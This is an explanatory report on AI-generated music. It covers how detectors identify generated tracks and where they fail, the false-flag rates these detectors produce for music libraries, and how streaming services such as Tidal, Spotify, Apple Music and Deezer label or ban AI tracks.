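The programme hurt independent ambient and jazz musicians, who lost places on playlists that might have brought them thousands of listeners. AI had little to do with any fall in their streaming income between 2017 and 2023. Generators now threaten the anonymous composers who replaced those musicians. A production company that owns its recordings and releases them under invented names could switch to generated music without any listener noticing, and the composer would lose the whole fee rather than 0.3 percent of it. Nobody can tell from upload counts how often this happens, because replacing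 100 commissioned tracks with 100 generated ones would barely change the total.

AI tracks could reduce the income of people who make mood music far more than that of other musicians. Suppose mood music accounts for 5 percent of all genuine streams, AI tracks account for 0.3 percent, and half of those AI plays are of mood music. AI tracks would then get 3 percent of mood music streams and about 0.16 percent of all other streams. If each AI play replaced a play of a human-made track of the same kind, someone who makes only sleep music would lose €30 of every €1,000, while a rock band would lose about €1.60.

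The real shares are unknown because Deezer doesn't publish its figures by genre, and Wu and colleagues used genres mainly to show how widely AI acts spread their releases. The most varied 1 percent of these acts each covered more than 12 genres, which suggests that mass uploaders are not concentrating on sleep music alone.

Some indirect evidence suggests that passive listeners hear AI tracks in clusters. Wu and colleagues simulated 500,000 people who started with a popular human-made track and then played 20 more, each picked at random from Spotify's recommendations. Only 4.4 percent of these hour-long sessions included an AI track, but once one had played, the next had a 39 percent chance of also being AI. Genre similarity explained little of this pattern.

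The simulation exaggerates how passive most listeners are, because real listeners skip songs and Spotify adjusts to their tastes. It is more realistic for someone asleep. A night of music is also eight times as long as the simulated session, so the recommendations have more chances to reach an AI track and then stay among similar tracks.

Spotify's rules do little to protect makers of mood music. In 2023 Spotify decided to treat recordings of noise, such as rain or static, differently from music when it pays royalties. This makes mass uploads of rain recordings less profitable, but a generated piano piece still counts as music. Deezer does more for these musicians by excluding AI tracks from its editorial playlists, as long as its detector recognises the tracks.

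## How AI-music detectors work and where they fail

Streaming services and music libraries need software to recognise AI music, because most people can't do it by ear. In an October 2025 survey for Deezer, Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Wendel reports that 97 percent failed the test.

However, the test used only three tracks, two AI-generated and one human-made. All three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Deezer doesn't explain what counted as failing. If respondents had to classify all three tracks correctly, someone who tossed a coin for each would pass 12.5 percent of the time. Only 3 percent passed, so these particular tracks may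 have misled people, or "don't know" may have counted as a failure.

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a blind test in which listeners compared an AI song with a human-made one. The listeners were volunteers, initially from a Brazilian university, and paid online participants. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. People use cues such as repetitive structure and synthetic-sounding vocals, but these don't help much with stock music, which often has no vocals and is repetitive whether a person or AI makes it.

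### Regular peaks in the spectrum

Software can find patterns that people can't hear. A detector usually starts by turning the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A held violin note appears as a stack of horizontal lines, and a drum hit as a vertical stripe.

Most AI generators make audio in two stages (Frohmann, Epure and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts*). One model composes a compressed version of the track, with far fewer values per second than a finished recording. A decoder then expands it into a sound wave, using upsampling layers that each multiply the number of values.

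Suppose one of these layers receives 6,000 values a second and turns each into eight, producing 48,000. It uses a different set of weights for each of the eight positions, then starts again with the first. Unless the weights balance perfectly, some positions come out slightly stronger than others, whatever the music is. This unevenness repeats 6,000 times a second, which adds a faint tone at 6,000 hertz and its multiples.

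Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, give the general rule. A layer that receives f values a second and multiplies them by k leaves peaks at these frequencies, where k/2 is rounded down:

0, f, 2f, … up to (k/2) × f

The example has five peaks, at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz. A decoder with several layers leaves a more complex pattern that combines the peaks from each layer.

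Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, proved mathematically that such layers leave regular peaks. They also trained the same decoder design on different music collections and found the peaks in the same places each time. The pattern therefore depends on the generator's design rather than its training music, so one detector can work across many genres.

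To find the peaks, the researchers average the spectrogram over time. Notes change, so their energy spreads across the spectrum, while the peaks stay at the same frequencies. The researchers then subtract a smooth baseline to isolate the peaks. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each frequency, adds up the weighted values and flags the track as AI-generated if the total is high enough. In the researchers' own tests, it was more than 99 percent accurate.

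Many other detectors use a neural network trained on whole spectrograms to tell AI tracks from human ones. The network may learn to detect the peaks, but it may also learn an accidental difference between the two sets of training files, such as sound quality.

### Detection from lyrics

A generator with a different decoder has its peaks in different places, so a detector trained on one generator can fail on another. In *Double Entendre*, a study from Deezer's research team, Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on human songs and Suno tracks and tested it on 260 Udio songs and 260 human ones. Its success rates on the two groups averaged 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If it recognised every human song, it found about 14 percent of the Udio ones.

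As an alternative, the researchers examined the lyrics. Speech recognition software transcribes the singing, a language model turns the transcript into numbers that represent its meaning and style, and a classifier compares these with human and AI lyrics. On Suno songs in nine languages, this method scored 91 percent, compared with the neural network's 97 percent. It still scored 86 percent on Udio songs, because lyrics don't depend on the decoder. A version that also analysed how the words were sung scored 95 percent on Suno songs and 88 percent on Udio songs.

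This method detects AI lyrics rather than AI music. When Suno generated songs from human-written lyrics, the text-based detectors scored only 65 to 68 percent at telling them from real songs. A garage owner who writes a jingle's words and generates the rest could therefore easily escape detection. Accuracy also varied by genre. The best text-based detector missed every AI song in Italian jazz and Turkish folk, for which it had few training examples, and wrongly flagged more human songs in English pop and rock. The method can't be used on instrumentals, which make up much of stock music.

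### The MUSEBENCH experiment

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on 361,166 tracks, more than three times as many as in the earlier collections it lists. The tracks include the output of ten generators. For eight of them, the researchers used software to describe the style of 19,903 human tracks, then used the descriptions as prompts. Matching the styles makes it harder for a detector to succeed by, for example, treating all techno as AI. The songs from the other two generators, Suno and Udio, came from an existing collection.

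Nine of the detectors were research systems, including Deezer's peak-finding method, which the team trained on 70 percent of the main collection. The other two, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, are commercial services that the team used as a customer would. Each detector normally received ten seconds of a track. The table shows six of the eleven:

| Detector | Human tracks wrongly flagged | AI tracks missed | Udio tracks missed without Udio in training | Older human tracks wrongly flagged |
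|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 71.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 20.2% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 60.3% |
| Deezer's method | 2.0% | 2.8% | 61.3% | 5.6% |
| Ircam Amplify | 9.0% | 28.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Resemble AI | 70.8% | 35.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first two columns of figures show results for familiar generators and for human music from the same sources as the training tracks. ResNet18 and AST, neural networks that use spectrograms, made almost no mistakes on these tracks.

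The commercial detectors did much worse. Ircam Amplify caught every Suno track but missed 93 percent of those from Riffusion, 79 percent from Google's Lyria RealTime and 30 percent from Udio. The Riffusion model dates from 2022, so missing it matters less than missing Lyria. Resemble AI, which is best known for detecting fake speech, missed 85 percent of the Suno tracks and flagged 71 percent of the human tracks as AI, so it was almost five times as likely to flag a human track as a Suno track.

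The comparison favours the research detectors, because they had trained on music from the same generators and human sources as the test tracks. It also provides little evidence about current versions of Suno, because the Suno tracks came from versions 2 to 3.5 and Suno has since reached version 6.

### Unfamiliar generators and older music

Liu and colleagues also trained each research detector on tracks from all but one generator, then tested it on tracks from the omitted generator. Deezer's method still found 98 percent of Suno tracks but missed more than 90 percent of those from Riffusion, Stable Audio Open and Lyria RealTime. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that Deezer's detector missed songs from two free generators. ResNet18 missed less than 1 percent of the tracks from any omitted generator, so it may have learned something common to all AI music.

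In another test, the researchers ran ResNet18 on 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before these generators existed, and it flagged 72 percent of them as AI. A possible but less favorable explanation for both results is that the model learned what its human training tracks sounded like and treated anything else as AI.

Deezer's method flagged only 5.6 percent of the older tracks. It seems to make the opposite mistake, classifying music as human unless it finds peaks it recognizes. This difference, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show, makes the method safer for a composer with an old catalogue but worse for a service that wants to catch a new generator.

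Detectors can also become outdated as generators improve. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, used five detectors trained on Suno 3.5 to score music released from 2021 to 2026. Scores for the artists with the most AI detections rose after Suno released that version in 2024, then later fell, probably because the artists had moved to newer versions of Suno rather than gone back to making music by hand.

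### Processed and edited recordings

People usually compress tracks, adjust the sound or cut them to length before they reach a detector, and this can weaken the evidence it relies on. In MUSEBENCH, Ircam Amplify missed 29 percent of AI tracks in the main test and between 26 and 64 percent after routine processing, depending on the type. The best research detectors performed much better, though the reliability of each varied with the type of processing.

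Speed changes are a problem for Deezer's method because they move the peaks. People often change a track's speed for innocent reasons, such as fitting it to a TikTok video. Dugelay and colleagues, some of whom work at Deezer, redesigned the detector to handle these changes. If a track plays 10 percent faster, a peak at 6,000 hertz moves to 6,600 and one at 12,000 moves to 13,200. The distance between the peaks changes, but the second is still at twice the frequency of the first. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the whole pattern shifts without changing shape. The new detector slides its learned pattern along this scale to find the best match.

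The researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI tracks found:

F1 = 2 × correct share × found share ÷ (correct share + found share)

The redesigned detector scored 0.986, where 1 is perfect, on Suno version 5 tracks whose speed the researchers had changed. When they changed the pitch, it still tended to give AI tracks higher scores than human ones, but many AI tracks fell below the threshold for a flag. The researchers suggest adjusting that threshold or training on more examples. They must also retrain the detector for each new generator, which takes less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card once they have the tracks.

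Detectors can also mistake edited human music for AI-generated music. For *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026), Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues collected AI versions of songs from YouTube, along with edited versions of the same songs, such as remixes and slowed-down copies. They trained a detector to tell the two apart and tested it on versions of songs that were not in its training data. It classified 28 percent of the ten-second edited clips as AI. When the researchers combined the clips from each video, its average success rate on AI and edited videos was 81 percent.

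The test covered only 15 songs, and the researchers couldn't be sure that everyone who edited a song had avoided AI tools. The detector's error rate also can't be applied directly to stock music, since remixes are often altered much more than a library track in a company video. But stock music customers edit tracks all the time, so a detector trained only on unedited recordings may wrongly flag the music in their videos.

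### How many flags are wrong

Even a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent can mislabel many musicians' work as AI-generated. In April 2026, Deezer was receiving about 75,000 AI tracks and 95,000 other tracks a day. If the others were all human-made, such a detector would wrongly flag 950 of them every day. If it also caught 98 percent of the AI tracks, it would correctly flag 73,500, so only 1.3 percent of its flags would be wrong.

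A music library would have a different problem. Suppose it receives 1,000 tracks, of which 50 are AI-generated. The same detector would find 49 of those and wrongly flag 9.5 of the 950 human ones, on average. The share of wrong flags is:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49) = 16 percent

About one in six flagged tracks would be the work of a human composer, compared with one in 78 at Deezer. The share is higher because the library receives far more human tracks for each AI track, not because the detector is less accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 tracks were AI-generated, about half the flags would be wrong.

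Error rates from MUSEBENCH give worse results for the library with 50 AI tracks:

| Detector | AI tracks found | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector above | 49 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Deezer's method, main test | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| Deezer's method, if all the human tracks were older | 49 | 53 | 52% |
| Ircam Amplify, main test | 36 | 86 | 71% |

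These are rough guides, because the library's mix of generators and human music would differ from the one in the experiment. The library could require a higher score before flagging a track, which would reduce false accusations but let more AI tracks through.

The detector's false positive rate would have to be about 0.05 percent, or one human track in 1,900, for only one flag in 100 to be wrong while it still found 49 AI tracks. A rate that low is hard to verify. MUSEBENCH's main test used about 2,000 human tracks, and a detector that flagged none of them could still plausibly have a true false positive rate of 0.15 percent.

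Wrong flags also fall unevenly on composers. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a composer who submits 200 tracks should expect two wrong flags, and someone whose style or equipment confuses the detector could get many more. Dugelay and colleagues warn that false accusations can do lasting damage to a musician's income and reputation. They recommend that a person review the evidence before anyone acts on a flag.

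### Short instrumentals and music under speech

Stock music often gives a detector less audio to analyze than a song does. A library may sell a five-second sting for a logo, or a 15-second version of a longer track. In MUSEBENCH, Deezer's method missed 2.8 percent of AI tracks when given ten seconds of each and 1.2 percent when given 30. Its false positive rate was 2.0 percent with ten seconds and 0.7 percent with 30. The 30-second test left out two generators whose tracks were too short, so the results aren't exactly comparable.

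Instrumentals are also harder to assess because they lack the clues in lyrics and singing. All the Suno and Udio tracks in MUSEBENCH were vocal music, so the experiment doesn't show how well detectors recognise Suno instrumentals, the kind of Suno track a library is most likely to receive. Stable Audio Open and Lyria RealTime, which supplied instrumentals, were among the hardest generators for Deezer's method to detect when it had not trained on them. These gaps matter for stock and advertising music because Artlist offers its customers a Lyria model and WPP offers its clients a newer Stable Audio model.

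The test closest to stock music used tracks from the Epidemic Sound library. In *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) had Suno continue 476 of these tracks, so each AI version closely resembled the human original. They then mixed both versions with speech, copying the volume and timing of music on television.

A simple neural network was almost perfect on five-second clips of music alone, but its F1 score fell to 0.28 on simulated programmes. The best detector on those programmes scored 0.61 overall, with 0.89 when the music played alone but only 0.33 when it was low in the background. The passages were also short, averaging 8.5 seconds for music alone and 4.2 seconds for music louder than the speech.

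AI music was even harder to detect in real television broadcasts. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues studied 40 hours of recordings from 2025 and early 2026. A detector trained on clean music scored 0.99 on clean tracks but 0.19 on the broadcasts. Training it on music mixed with speech raised the broadcast score to 0.47. Most of the errors were AI tracks the detector missed, rather than human-made music it flagged as AI.

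The recordings were low-quality copies of the kind that monitoring companies keep, so a detector might do better with the original broadcast. But the researchers used only AI tracks that five detectors had all recognised in clean form. Detectors could miss more tracks when the AI music is harder to recognise even in clean form.

A collecting society would therefore do better to check a clean copy when a composer registers a track. It could then find later uses through audio fingerprinting, which matches a broadcast to a known recording. López-Ayala and colleagues used fingerprinting to find the tracks in their television archive. Fingerprinting would miss a cue that a producer generated for one programme and never registered, but nobody would claim royalties for that cue.

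### Partly generated tracks

When a track mixes human and generated parts, such as a played piano and generated drums, the human part can mask the traces of the generated one. Some generated instruments also leave fainter traces than others. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) compared the average spectra of real and AI versions of separate parts and found them almost identical for bass, very slightly different for vocals and noticeably different for guitar.

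That comparison covers only frequencies up to 5,000 hertz and smooths out the narrow peaks that Deezer's method detects, so a detector could find more evidence than the comparison shows. But a detector trained on whole AI tracks may still miss a generated bass line under a real band, which makes it a poor way to count the session players who lose bookings to AI.

MUSEBENCH includes 9,887 human-AI mixtures, made by having a generator remix human tracks according to musicians' suggestions. ResNet18 missed none of the mixtures, but Deezer's method missed 37 percent and Ircam Amplify 40 percent. A human recording with one generated instrument would probably be harder to detect, because the generator in this test produced all of the final audio.

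A correct flag may not be enough to decide what to do with a partly generated track. Some collecting societies accept such works, but they can't learn how much of a track a person made from a detector that only labels it "AI" or "human". A library that removed every track with any sign of AI would treat a composer who generated a shaker part the same as someone who generated a whole track by typing one sentence into Suno.

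### Watermarks and provenance records

AI companies could make detection easier by adding a watermark, a pattern too faint to hear that software built to look for it can find. The peaks from upsampling layers are accidental, but a watermark's designer can choose a pattern that almost never occurs by chance. A random sequence of 40 ones and zeros has about a one in a trillion chance of matching a particular code. Even if the software accepted up to four wrong digits, the chance would be about one in 11 million. A library with 950 human tracks could expect no false flags if the software worked as designed.

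The absence of a detectable watermark doesn't prove that a track is human-made. The track may come from an older generator or one that doesn't add watermarks, and heavy processing can damage the pattern. In a partly generated track, a surviving watermark would show that someone had used AI, but not how much.

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies whose systems generate audio to mark the output so that software can detect it. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Tunio, an audio company that watermarks its own output. PPC Land (2026) reports that the European Commission published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice in July. Libraries will still have to deal with years of tracks generated before the rule took effect.

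A different approach is to attach a provenance record to the file, stating who made it, with which software and with what later changes. A digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the record. Frohmann and colleagues noted in 2025 that the music industry had not widely adopted either signed records or watermarks. A missing record proves little, since many composers use software that doesn't create one and some programs discard it when they save a file.

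Composers who keep their working files already have an informal version of such a record. If a library flagged 59 tracks out of 1,000, it could ask each composer for the recording session, including the separate parts, edits and earlier drafts. Separate parts alone would not be enough, because Suno supplies those too. Deezer could hardly do this for more than 70,000 flagged tracks a day, but it could check only when a musician disputes a flag. Session files can either clear a composer or reveal AI use, as D'Addario found when it published one.

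## Undisclosed AI music: platform labels, Tidal's ban and the tracks that were missed

A streaming service can use uploaders' declarations or a detector to identify AI-generated tracks. By late 2026 most large services used at least one of these, and Tidal had decided to delete every track it judged fully AI-generated. Yet AI acts with millions of plays still appeared without a label.

### From uploader to listener

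Independent musicians usually reach Spotify or Apple Music through a distributor. They enter the title, artist and songwriters in an upload form, and the distributor sends this information to many services with the recording. Jack Righteous' *Apple Music Rejecting AI Music?*, a guide for uploaders, explains that the data is sent in a standard format called DDEX. DDEX may have a field for AI use that the distributor's form lacks, so an uploader who wants to declare an AI-generated vocal may have nowhere to do it.

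The uploader usually knows best how a track was made but has the most to lose by disclosing AI use. On Deezer, for example, an AI label keeps a track out of recommendations. Distributors have little reason to ask, because they earn fees or a share of royalties from the uploaders they would have to turn away. Streaming services gain less from undisclosed AI use, since they pay out much the same royalty pool whichever tracks people play, but checking tracks costs money and wrong labels anger musicians.

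If a generated track earns $200 a year and an AI label would halve that, an uploader who declares AI use loses $100. Staying silent loses the same amount if the service adds the label immediately, and less if the service adds it later or never. Silence is therefore the better choice unless the service punishes it. The stock image website that Goldberg and Lam studied suspended sellers who lied and removed all their images.

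Some distributors do their own checks. MusicHub estimates the probability that a recording contains AI-generated content, and its staff review any recording with a high estimate. It rejects music in which AI does most of the audible creative work but allows generated parts in a supporting role. A distributor can do this more easily than a streaming service that receives nearly 200,000 tracks a day.

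Falsely crediting a song to a real artist can do more harm than failing to label it as AI-generated. *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* (Bonk, 2026) describes a distribution loophole that lets scammers add songs to real bands' profiles and collect the royalties. Spotify now has a tool that lets artists block AI uploads under their names, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026).

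### The Velvet Sundown

The best-known early case of undisclosed AI music was The Velvet Sundown, a band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and gained more than 850,000 monthly listeners, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025). Spotify did not label AI music at the time, and The Next Web (2025) noted that most of Spotify's rivals had barely commented on the subject.

In July, a man who claimed to speak for the band told Rolling Stone that its music was AI-generated. He had previously denied this, and he later said he had no real connection with the band. The band's Spotify profile then acknowledged the use of AI, but Stuff (2025) pointed out that listeners had to search for the description.

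In August 2025, Spotify said it didn't dictate whether artists used their real names, a band name or a pseudonym (GBH, 2025). A year later, Spotify announced a badge for AI acts that pose as human.

### Apple, Spotify and the services that scan

In March 2026, Apple introduced AI tags for recordings, compositions, artwork and music videos, and let labels and distributors decide what qualified. Anthony (2026), in *Apple's New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, complained that Apple described the tags as both required and optional, and that Apple took a missing tag to mean no AI was used. A track would therefore look the same whether its maker had truthfully declared no AI use or its distributor's form had no AI field.

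Apple tightened the rule in August. Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) reports that providers must now add a tag whenever AI created "a material portion" of the content. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) adds that listeners would see the labels later in the year. *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple also has a tool to check the declarations. The company could therefore find many untagged tracks itself, but it told providers by email that they were "best positioned to know" how they had made their content.

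Spotify began testing AI credits in April 2026 for artists who choose to disclose AI use. The credits can specify what AI generated, such as lyrics, vocals or an instrument. *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026) describes a separate "AI Persona" badge that was due from mid-September. The badge applies to the artist rather than the recording, so a real singer who releases a fully AI-generated track would not get one.

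Spotify's removal of 75 million tracks is a poor measure of its action against AI, because many may have been ordinary spam. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports that Spotify announced the figure in September 2025. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) describes 75 million AI tracks in an announcement from October 2026, which may refer to a second removal or repeat the earlier figure. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Spotify took another 50 million tracks out of its recommendations without deleting them.

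Deezer and Qobuz use detectors to label AI tracks, including undeclared ones. Deezer started in June 2025, and Qobuz announced its system in February 2026. Music Business Worldwide reports that Qobuz tags AI tracks and removes only those that impersonate artists or are used to manipulate streams, although Stereogum lists it among the services that ban AI music.

In January 2026, Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made wholly or substantially with AI. It appears to rely on users' reports and manual review, according to the law firm CMS. This probably works best against acts that attract attention, since most people can't recognise AI music by ear.

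| Service | Rule in early December 2026 | Main way of finding AI music |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Providers must tag any material use of AI | Declaration, with a tool to check |
| Spotify | Optional credits, and badges for AI acts that seem human | Declaration for credits |
| YouTube | Uploaders must disclose AI use | Declaration |
| Deezer | Labels fully AI-generated tracks and does not recommend them | Detection |
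| Qobuz | Labels AI tracks and removes impostors | Detection |
| Tidal | Bans fully AI-generated tracks from 9 December | Detection and declaration |
| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or substantially with AI | User reports and manual review |

The rules can give different results for the same track. If a live band records a song with an AI-generated lead vocal, Apple requires a tag, while Spotify shows a credit only if the band declares it. Deezer and Tidal would probably take no action because people played the instruments. Bandcamp might remove the track, depending on how it interprets "substantially".

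The advertising agency TBWA\Chiat\Day has tried labelling human-made music instead. ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026) reports that the agency's tool, Played by Humans, scans tracks for signs of AI and gives a stamp to those that pass, and that it had examined more than 1.6 million tracks by June. If the tool misses an AI track, however, the stamp misleads listeners, which is worse than giving them no information.

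### Tidal's ban

Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, went from labels to a ban in five months. It stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music on 29 June 2026 and introduced an AI badge on 15 July. On 24 November it announced that it would start deleting such music on 9 December and bar distributors from delivering it. Houghton (2026) reports in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* that Tidal will also reject any track whose metadata identifies it as made solely with AI tools.

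A version of Tidal's *AI Policy* from before the ban defined AI-generated recordings as those "wholly generated using generative artificial intelligence". The company acknowledged that a track could go unlabelled even if it was 99 percent AI-generated. It limited the rule to wholly generated recordings because detectors could not reliably judge partial use, and it planned to include "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detectors improved.

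Tidal takes no action over AI-generated compositions, so a human performance of an AI song can stay on the platform. For example, ArtistDirect reports that the composer Adrian Younge and his ensemble recorded a live version of "Through My Soul", a hit by the AI act Enlly Blue. If Tidal identifies the original as AI-generated, it will delete that recording, but Younge's version can stay even if AI wrote the whole song.

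The opposite case, in which a person writes a song and Suno performs it, is less clear. Boles counts music written by a human artist among the AI-assisted tracks that Tidal still allows. But the recording itself would be entirely AI-generated, and a detector that analyses only the sound can't identify who wrote the words.

In the 90 days before the announcement, Tidal classified 43 percent of deliveries as wholly AI-generated, peaking at over 60 percent on 6 November. It had tagged about 27 million tracks, or 6.3 percent of its catalogue, and attributed 94 percent of them to Suno. Suno's true share may be lower, because Tidal uses Ircam Amplify, which recognised Suno much more reliably than other generators in the MUSEBENCH experiment.

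Tidal's head, Robert Andersen, expects to delete 29 million tracks, and Boles notes that no report explains why the figure is higher than 27 million. New deliveries could account for part of the difference. Tidal expects to turn away 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day, so about 1.2 million more would have arrived between the announcement and the ban.

Andersen's main evidence that listeners won't miss the music is that 96 percent of the tagged tracks had no plays in the previous three months. Somebody played the other million or so. The figure would also be more useful alongside one for human-made tracks, since many of those must go unplayed on a small service too.

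The ban should bring musicians little extra money, because Tidal had already stopped paying royalties on the AI tracks it recognised, and those its detector misses can go on earning. This weakens Landymore's suggestion that AI tracks would have reduced musicians' revenue had Tidal not removed them. Musicians benefit mainly because fewer AI tracks compete with them for attention and fewer impersonate them. Tidal had already removed over 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists.

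Ending royalties on Tidal did not stop the uploads, probably because distributors send the same track to many services at once, so an uploader can still hope to earn money on Spotify. The ban has the same weakness unless distributors reject the track for every service. It also gives uploaders more reason to hide their use of AI, because a track declared as AI-generated no longer reaches Tidal's listeners.

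### Mistakes and appeals

Ircam Amplify claims a false positive rate below 0.02 percent. Based on Tidal's figures, about 400 million tracks in its catalogue have no AI tag. If the claim is correct and Tidal has scanned all of those tracks, Tidal could have wrongly tagged up to 80,000 human recordings. At the same rate, it would wrongly reject up to about 22 new human recordings a day, or 8,000 a year.

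Ircam Amplify's 9 percent false-positive rate in MUSEBENCH can't apply to Tidal's whole catalogue, because it would have produced about 36 million wrong tags, more than the total number of tags. Tidal may use a newer version of the detector or require a higher score before it tags a track. Neither possibility confirms the company's figure of 0.02 percent, and even a rate of 0.2 percent would mean some 800,000 wrongly tagged recordings.

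Musicians may not notice when a streaming service deletes their tracks. Listeners might complain if a popular song disappeared, but nobody is likely to miss an old instrumental with no recent plays. Composers who put their unused library tracks on streaming services would be especially likely to overlook a deletion.

Before the ban, musicians could appeal a wrong tag through Tidal's support form, but Tidal invited appeals from people who "did not use AI to create the recording". A guitarist who generated only the drum part would not meet this condition, even though Tidal's rules allow such a track. Boles found no description of an appeals process in the reports of the ban.

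MusicHub also accepts appeals, but only "eligible" ones. A musician can try another distributor if one rejects a track, but has no other way onto Tidal if Tidal deletes it.

Almost a third of the artists SubmitHub flagged in 2026 denied using AI, but a denial is hard to prove without session files or early drafts. Someone who recorded a piece in one take on a phone may have neither.

### The leaked label check

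On 7 December 2026, The Guardian reported on a leaked study of AI labels by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI tracks with millions of plays lacked labels on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The same release could be labeled on one service but not on another. The record company rated Deezer the most consistent.

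The acts included Enlly Blue and Sienna Rose. ArtistDirect reports that Enlly Blue had released six albums and that "Through My Soul" had more than 11 million views on YouTube by June. A column published by ArcaMax attributes Rose to Nostalgic Records, a label that releases only AI music. Neither Houghton nor the account by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı specifies which services left which act unlabelled.

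Neither account explains how the record company chose the tracks or established that they were AI-generated. If it started with acts already known to be AI, its check could show that services miss obvious cases, but not what share of AI tracks they miss. Major labels also compete with these acts for streams and have an interest in stricter rules. But the finding doesn't rest entirely on the record company's word, because The Guardian asked the services about particular tracks and most of them replied:

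| Service | Response |
|---|---|
| Spotify | Labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans |
| Apple Music | Is asking labels and distributors to review the tracks and add tags |
| YouTube | Updated the tracks |
| Deezer | Expects a future update to catch them |
| Tidal | Did not respond |

Spotify's response does not explain the missing badges, because some of the acts were presenting themselves as human and still had no badge when the article appeared. The company also said that it doesn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists, but it can only exclude the AI tracks it recognises. Wu and colleagues found AI tracks in 4.4 percent of the listening sessions they simulated from Spotify's recommendations, though probably before Spotify removed 50 million tracks from those recommendations.

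Apple asked the distributors that had failed to tag the tracks to add the tags. Anadolu reports that Apple did not say whether it would label the tracks itself. This is compatible with Houghton's account, because Apple could ask distributors to add tags without promising to add them if they refused.

Deezer blamed uploaders who use tools to remove traces of AI from their audio. This may explain misses by a service that looks for such traces, but not why services that rely on uploaders' declarations miss tracks that Deezer has labelled. The copyright campaigner Ed Newton-Rex told The Guardian that enforcement depends too much on uploaders' honesty. The incentives support his view, especially if an uploader who says nothing risks only a late label.

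### Undisclosed tracks in shops and music libraries

Unlabelled AI music can also reach people who don't use a streaming service. In a June column, a Music Business Worldwide writer described hearing a song by an act called Sunlashed in a branch of the British clothes shop Next. Deezer labelled the act as AI, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music did not. Whoever chose the shop's music may not have known the act was AI, particularly if they found the song on one of those three services.

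Such tracks could reach music libraries the same way they reach distributors, through a composer who doesn't mention AI. D'Addario's guitar video shows this can happen with commissioned music, since the company said it had received false information about the track. The leaked study and the streaming services' counts don't cover libraries, so they don't show how common the problem is there. A library that buys from a few composers it knows should have less trouble than a marketplace with thousands of sellers.

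A customer who licenses an undisclosed AI track bears much of the legal risk. If the track closely copies an existing song, the song's owner can sue the customer for using it in an advert. Under US law, not knowing about the copying is generally no defence. The customer could claim against the library if the licence includes an indemnity, as some of Artlist's plans for large companies do.

The library could in turn claim against the composer, since contracts normally require composers to promise that their work is original. But a composer who earned £200 from the track probably couldn't cover the costs of a lawsuit over a national advert, so the library would pay, or the customer would if its plan had no indemnity.

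Undisclosed AI use can cause problems even when a track copies nothing. A fully AI-generated track probably has no copyright in the United States, so a brand that paid a music library for exclusive rights could not enforce them. A composer who conceals AI use from PRS could also collect broadcast royalties that should have gone to other members.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies such as Suno to mark the audio made by music generators they offer in the EU, and this duty now covers both old and new generators. The Act doesn't require streaming services to look for the mark or show listeners a label.

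People and companies that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The Act's definition includes audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely seem authentic. An AI clone of a famous singer's performance should qualify, but an invented singer like Sienna Rose probably doesn't, because she resembles no particular person. Ordinary generated piano music in a company film is very unlikely to count. The duty is lighter for clearly artistic works, whose makers can disclose the AI use in a way that doesn't spoil enjoyment of the work.

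China's rules go further and, since September 2025, have required AI companies to label what their systems generate, users to declare AI content when they post it, and online platforms to check. A platform must label content as AI-generated if the file's metadata identifies it as such, and as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it. If neither does but the platform finds traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. The same approach would let a music service warn listeners about a track without treating a detector's result as proof.
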